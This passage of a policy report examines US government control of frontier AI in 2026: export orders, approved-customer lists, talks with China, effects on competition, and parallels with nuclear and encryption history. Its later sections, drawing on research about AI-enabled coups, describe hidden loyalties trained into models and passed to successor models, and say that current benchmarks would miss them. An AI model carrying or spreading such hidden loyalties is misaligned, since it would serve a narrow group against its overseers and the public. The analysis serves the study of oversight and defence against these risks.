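A company in Toronto or Warsaw can protect itself by keeping a second supplier or by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where the commerce secretary cannot order it shut off. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the order gave foreigners a reason to adopt the products the United States least wants them to use. Governments can also fund their own models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. That project came before the shutdown, and such models are far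 weaker than Fable. It is unclear how many customers switched, and since the shutdown was short, many probably waited.

South-East Asian countries have more at stake in the chip rule. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, cites Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across the region's data centres. But days before the rule appeared, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips. If it passes one, American pressure will have led to enforcement that Washington could not easily provide itself. Malaysia can't easily replace Nvidia's chips, so it has good reason to cooperate. Foreign customers of AI models have more alternatives, so restrictions on models seem more likely than restrictions on chips to drive business away.

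### The talks with China

The two governments kept negotiating while they tightened controls and traded accusations. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

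So far this has changed the argument very little. Commerce announced its chip rule days before the Shenzhen summit and put it into force on the summit's last day, so Washington evidently did not think talking to China required it to relax its restrictions. An agreement that people should control AI also does not settle who should have the chips.

The talks make the future of the controls less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If Trump trades chips for soybean purchases or mineral supplies, he will weaken the claim that the controls exist for security, as the revenue deals did. Trading chips for limits on dangerous AI would be easier to justify, because both sides of the bargain would concern the same threat.

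A firm agreement could also address the accelerationists' complaint about delay. If China held back its models for a 30-day review, an American review of the same length would not reduce the American lead. Each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and open-weight models would be the easiest place to start because their release dates are public.

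## Does government control weaken competition and concentrate power?

Restrictions that push foreign customers towards Chinese developers can also change which American companies succeed. When the government decides who may use a new model, the companies it picks gain a commercial advantage, even if it picks them for good security reasons. A larger worry is that control over access could let a few officials or executives use advanced AI to escape the limits other people place on them.

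### Who got early access

A security company that gets a powerful model early can build a better product than its competitors. Ropes & Gray warned that choosing trusted partners could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models first.

AI developers drew up the first access lists themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Indian payment companies soon asked for access so they could check their own systems (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). By early June about 200 organisations had access, but Anthropic would not name the 150 newest (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

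On 26 June, officials took over part of the decision about who could use new AI models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration and did not name them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The same day, the government let more than 100 organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5, many of them among the 500 largest American companies. It did not explain how it had chosen them, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

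In July a source told CNBC that future lists of partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). By September many companies wanted to become trusted partners, but outsiders still didn't know how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

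Large companies clearly did well, but nobody can calculate how well because no complete list is public. They would also dominate a fair list, because so many people depend on their software. When Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small businesses. Trump's June order directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. No public figures show how many of these organisations have received a covered model.

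The commercial advantage of early access depends heavily on what partners may do with the model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview for finding software flaws, but GPT-5.6 was a general-purpose model, so its approved customers could presumably use it for ordinary business too. Their head start lasted about twelve days, but a permanent system of approved-customer lists would give a similar advantage with every new model. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for access based on what an organisation does, which would at least let a small company see whether it qualified.

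### Small developers, clearances and contracts

Small AI developers have had less chance to influence the review process. Smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the administration's talks with companies, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), though a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three labs that commented on its draft framework, according to Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models.

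Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models. This helps some small developers, because a start-up that publishes its weights avoids the review. A start-up with a closed model gets no exemption and may not have seen the rules.

Security clearances favour companies that already work for the government. A company can get a facility clearance only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it, usually for a particular contract. A start-up without classified contracts therefore struggles to get the clearance it needs to win them. Even Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. The NSA's secret benchmark makes clearances more valuable, because a developer without cleared staff may learn little about why its model passed the threshold.

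Government contracts have gone to large developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The sums are small for companies that spend billions on compute, but the work gives them experience with classified networks and contacts among the officials who will award future contracts.

There seems to be no published evidence that the testing scheme or the clearance rules have kept any developer out of the market. The cost of compute probably excludes far more developers. A newer company can still get close to the frontier, as Moonshot did in July when its Kimi K3 largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but Moonshot is Chinese and does not need the White House's goodwill.

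### Whether rivals gain from one-off orders

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether an order against one company helps its competitors. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks the share of its customers that pay for each lab's products. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic and 35.9 per cent paid OpenAI in January, before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By April, Anthropic led OpenAI 34.4 per cent to 32.3 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

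The designation evidently didn't drive away ordinary business customers. But Anthropic might have grown even faster without it, and a judge suspended part of it in late March. Ramp's figures also count customers rather than spending, so they might not show the loss of a few large defence contractors.

The June export order helped Anthropic's American rivals less than it might have. OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline, and Fortune (2026) had already raised the possibility of similar controls on OpenAI and Google. A customer who wanted a supplier safe from government orders had no obvious American choice. Some of Anthropic's early partners, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout (OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*), which left them better off than later customers.

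No published figures isolate the effect of the 18-day shutdown on market shares, and isolating it would be hard because GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese open-weight model, came out the same month. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

So far, one-off orders have not visibly changed who leads the market, but they could still discourage competition. An investor choosing between two labs might prefer the one on better terms with the White House, especially after a court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

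### The nuclear monopoly of 1946

The United States has put a whole new technology under state ownership once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, and of almost every plant that could make it. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission ran the system. The law made most nuclear information secret by default and ended nearly all sharing even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

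The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from testing an atomic bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952, but it did keep private companies out of nuclear power in the United States. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, partly because it feared that other countries would develop nuclear power first. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had gained expertise as government contractors, went on to dominate American reactor sales. This history supports the worry about clearances, because companies inside a secret programme can keep their advantage long after the government opens the market.

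The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and judge whether reactors were safe. Critics thought it judged safety badly, and Congress split the agency up in 1974. The same conflict would arise if the government owned part of a lab whose models it reviewed.

The comparison with AI is poor in an important way, because in 1946 there was no commercial nuclear industry to take over. The government had paid for nearly all the work. Private investors built the AI industry, and about a billion people already use its products. It is also much harder to stop a model from spreading than uranium, since a thief can copy the weights without removing anything. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but the chips used to train a dangerous model can also run harmless ones.

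### Encryption, 1996 to 2000

Export controls on encryption are a closer parallel to the order against Anthropic. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. American companies could generally export only weak versions, many of them with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student used spare computing time to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days.

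President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient export system in late 1996. For two years, companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000, Commerce let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review.

By then foreign companies had filled much of the gap. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls also left a lasting security problem, because many websites kept supporting the weak export versions. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

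This is good evidence that export controls can hurt American companies without keeping a technology from foreigners. But one skilled programmer could write strong encryption, whereas a frontier model needs billions of dollars' worth of compute. Few foreign companies can offer a substitute for Fable, so export controls on it may work for longer. Encryption is also mainly defensive, while people can also use a model that finds software flaws to attack. The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models best, because anyone can copy them just as freely.

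### How AI could help a few people seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a state, even an established democracy. Until now such a takeover has needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

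AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of that protection. A president or general could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside a lab could also train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army and civil service later adopted. Because models help to build their successors, each generation might pass the loyalty to the next. Or a few people could have sole access to the best systems and use thousands of copies to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

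Much of this depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Current models can't patrol a city, and people can still cut the power to a data centre. Coups are also very rare in rich, long-established democracies, but that record is only partly reassuring because it comes from a time when anyone planning a coup needed many people to cooperate.

### Which forms of control raise the risk

A single national project would raise the risk most, because it would put the best systems under one chain of command and leave no comparable lab outside it. Davidson and his co-authors advise governments not to centralise AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

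Early access raises the risk much less if it is short. During a 30-day review, the government has a model that the public lacks, but it has little time to use that advantage. The danger would grow if officials delayed public release for a year while the intelligence agencies used the model.

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause is harder to judge. It doesn't permit a coup, which would be illegal. But a model trained to do whatever its commander calls lawful would carry out even a plainly illegal order, which a human soldier has a duty to refuse. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring its models to refuse certain orders, such as firing on peaceful protesters, whoever gives them. These would be built-in refusals like those it objected to in Claude, but the law would set the limits instead of a supplier.

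Some controls would lower the risk. Inspectors could look for hidden loyalties, and strict security could stop an insider from secretly altering a model. If labs had to tell several branches of government what their systems can do, that knowledge would not be limited to a small group. The current review does little of this. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, so it would probably miss a model that secretly obeyed one person but hacked no better than others.

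### The case against leaving power with executives

Without public control, much of the same power belongs to a handful of executives. They have easier access to a model's training than any official does, so they are better placed to give it a hidden loyalty. Voters can't remove them, and sometimes other shareholders can't either. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

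The companies already use some of this power when they choose who gets access to their restricted models. Before the government intervened, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was vetting security researchers for its own restricted model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Both companies had a commercial interest in whom they chose. When officials began making some of these choices, Representative Lori Trahan complained that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint also largely applied when the companies chose alone, though a company that chooses unfairly can lose customers to a competitor.

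A company has no police or army, so to seize power it would need either help from inside the government or AI strong enough to overpower the government. Public inspection helps protect against such a takeover. The government already has police, courts and soldiers, so giving it exclusive use of the best AI is more dangerous than giving a company exclusive use. The safest controls are probably those that let the state see what a lab is doing without letting a few officials command the lab.

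### What each check can stop

Most of the available checks work only against some abuses.

| Check | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Orders that break a law or the Constitution | Nobody can sue over a secret, and a short order may end before a ruling |
| Congress | Programmes it refuses to fund, and practices it bans | A majority may prefer not to look |
| Inspectors | Hidden changes to a model | The official they should report may be their boss |
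| Several competing labs | Dependence on one company or one flawed model | A customer can switch to a more obedient lab |
| Published rules | Unequal treatment that others can recognise | They need someone to enforce them |

Suppose federal agencies use a model that refuses to compile files on the president's political opponents. A White House official calls the lab's chief executive and asks for a new version without that safeguard. The official mentions that the Commerce Department could send another private letter, and suggests keeping no written record.

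First, published rules would help. If the law required a written request and a permanent record for every change to a government model's safeguards, the executive would know the call was improper and could cite the law when refusing. Under the secret framework, the executive might not know whether officials were allowed to ask.

Competition would help less, because if this lab refused, the official could try another, much as the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when Anthropic rejected its terms. Rival labs could test each other's public products for suspicious changes, but they couldn't test a version that runs only on government machines.

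An inspector has the best chance of discovering the change. The inspector could give the old and new versions the same few thousand requests and see that the new one no longer refused to compile the files. But the inspector must be free to report it. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector who also reported to Congress would be harder to silence.

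If they learned of the phone call, a judge could forbid the agencies to use the altered model, and a congressional committee could make the official testify under oath. But neither is likely to discover the call without help. Gold reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the review framework and its legal basis, but a lawsuit like that can only obtain existing documents, so it would not reveal a call that left no record.

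The lab's staff might reveal the change even if every official check failed. People have to retrain, test and install the model, and any of them could tell a journalist or a member of Congress. Congress could make that more likely by protecting them from dismissal and prosecution. This safeguard will weaken as AI does more of the labs' engineering, because the executive will need fewer people to make the change in secret.
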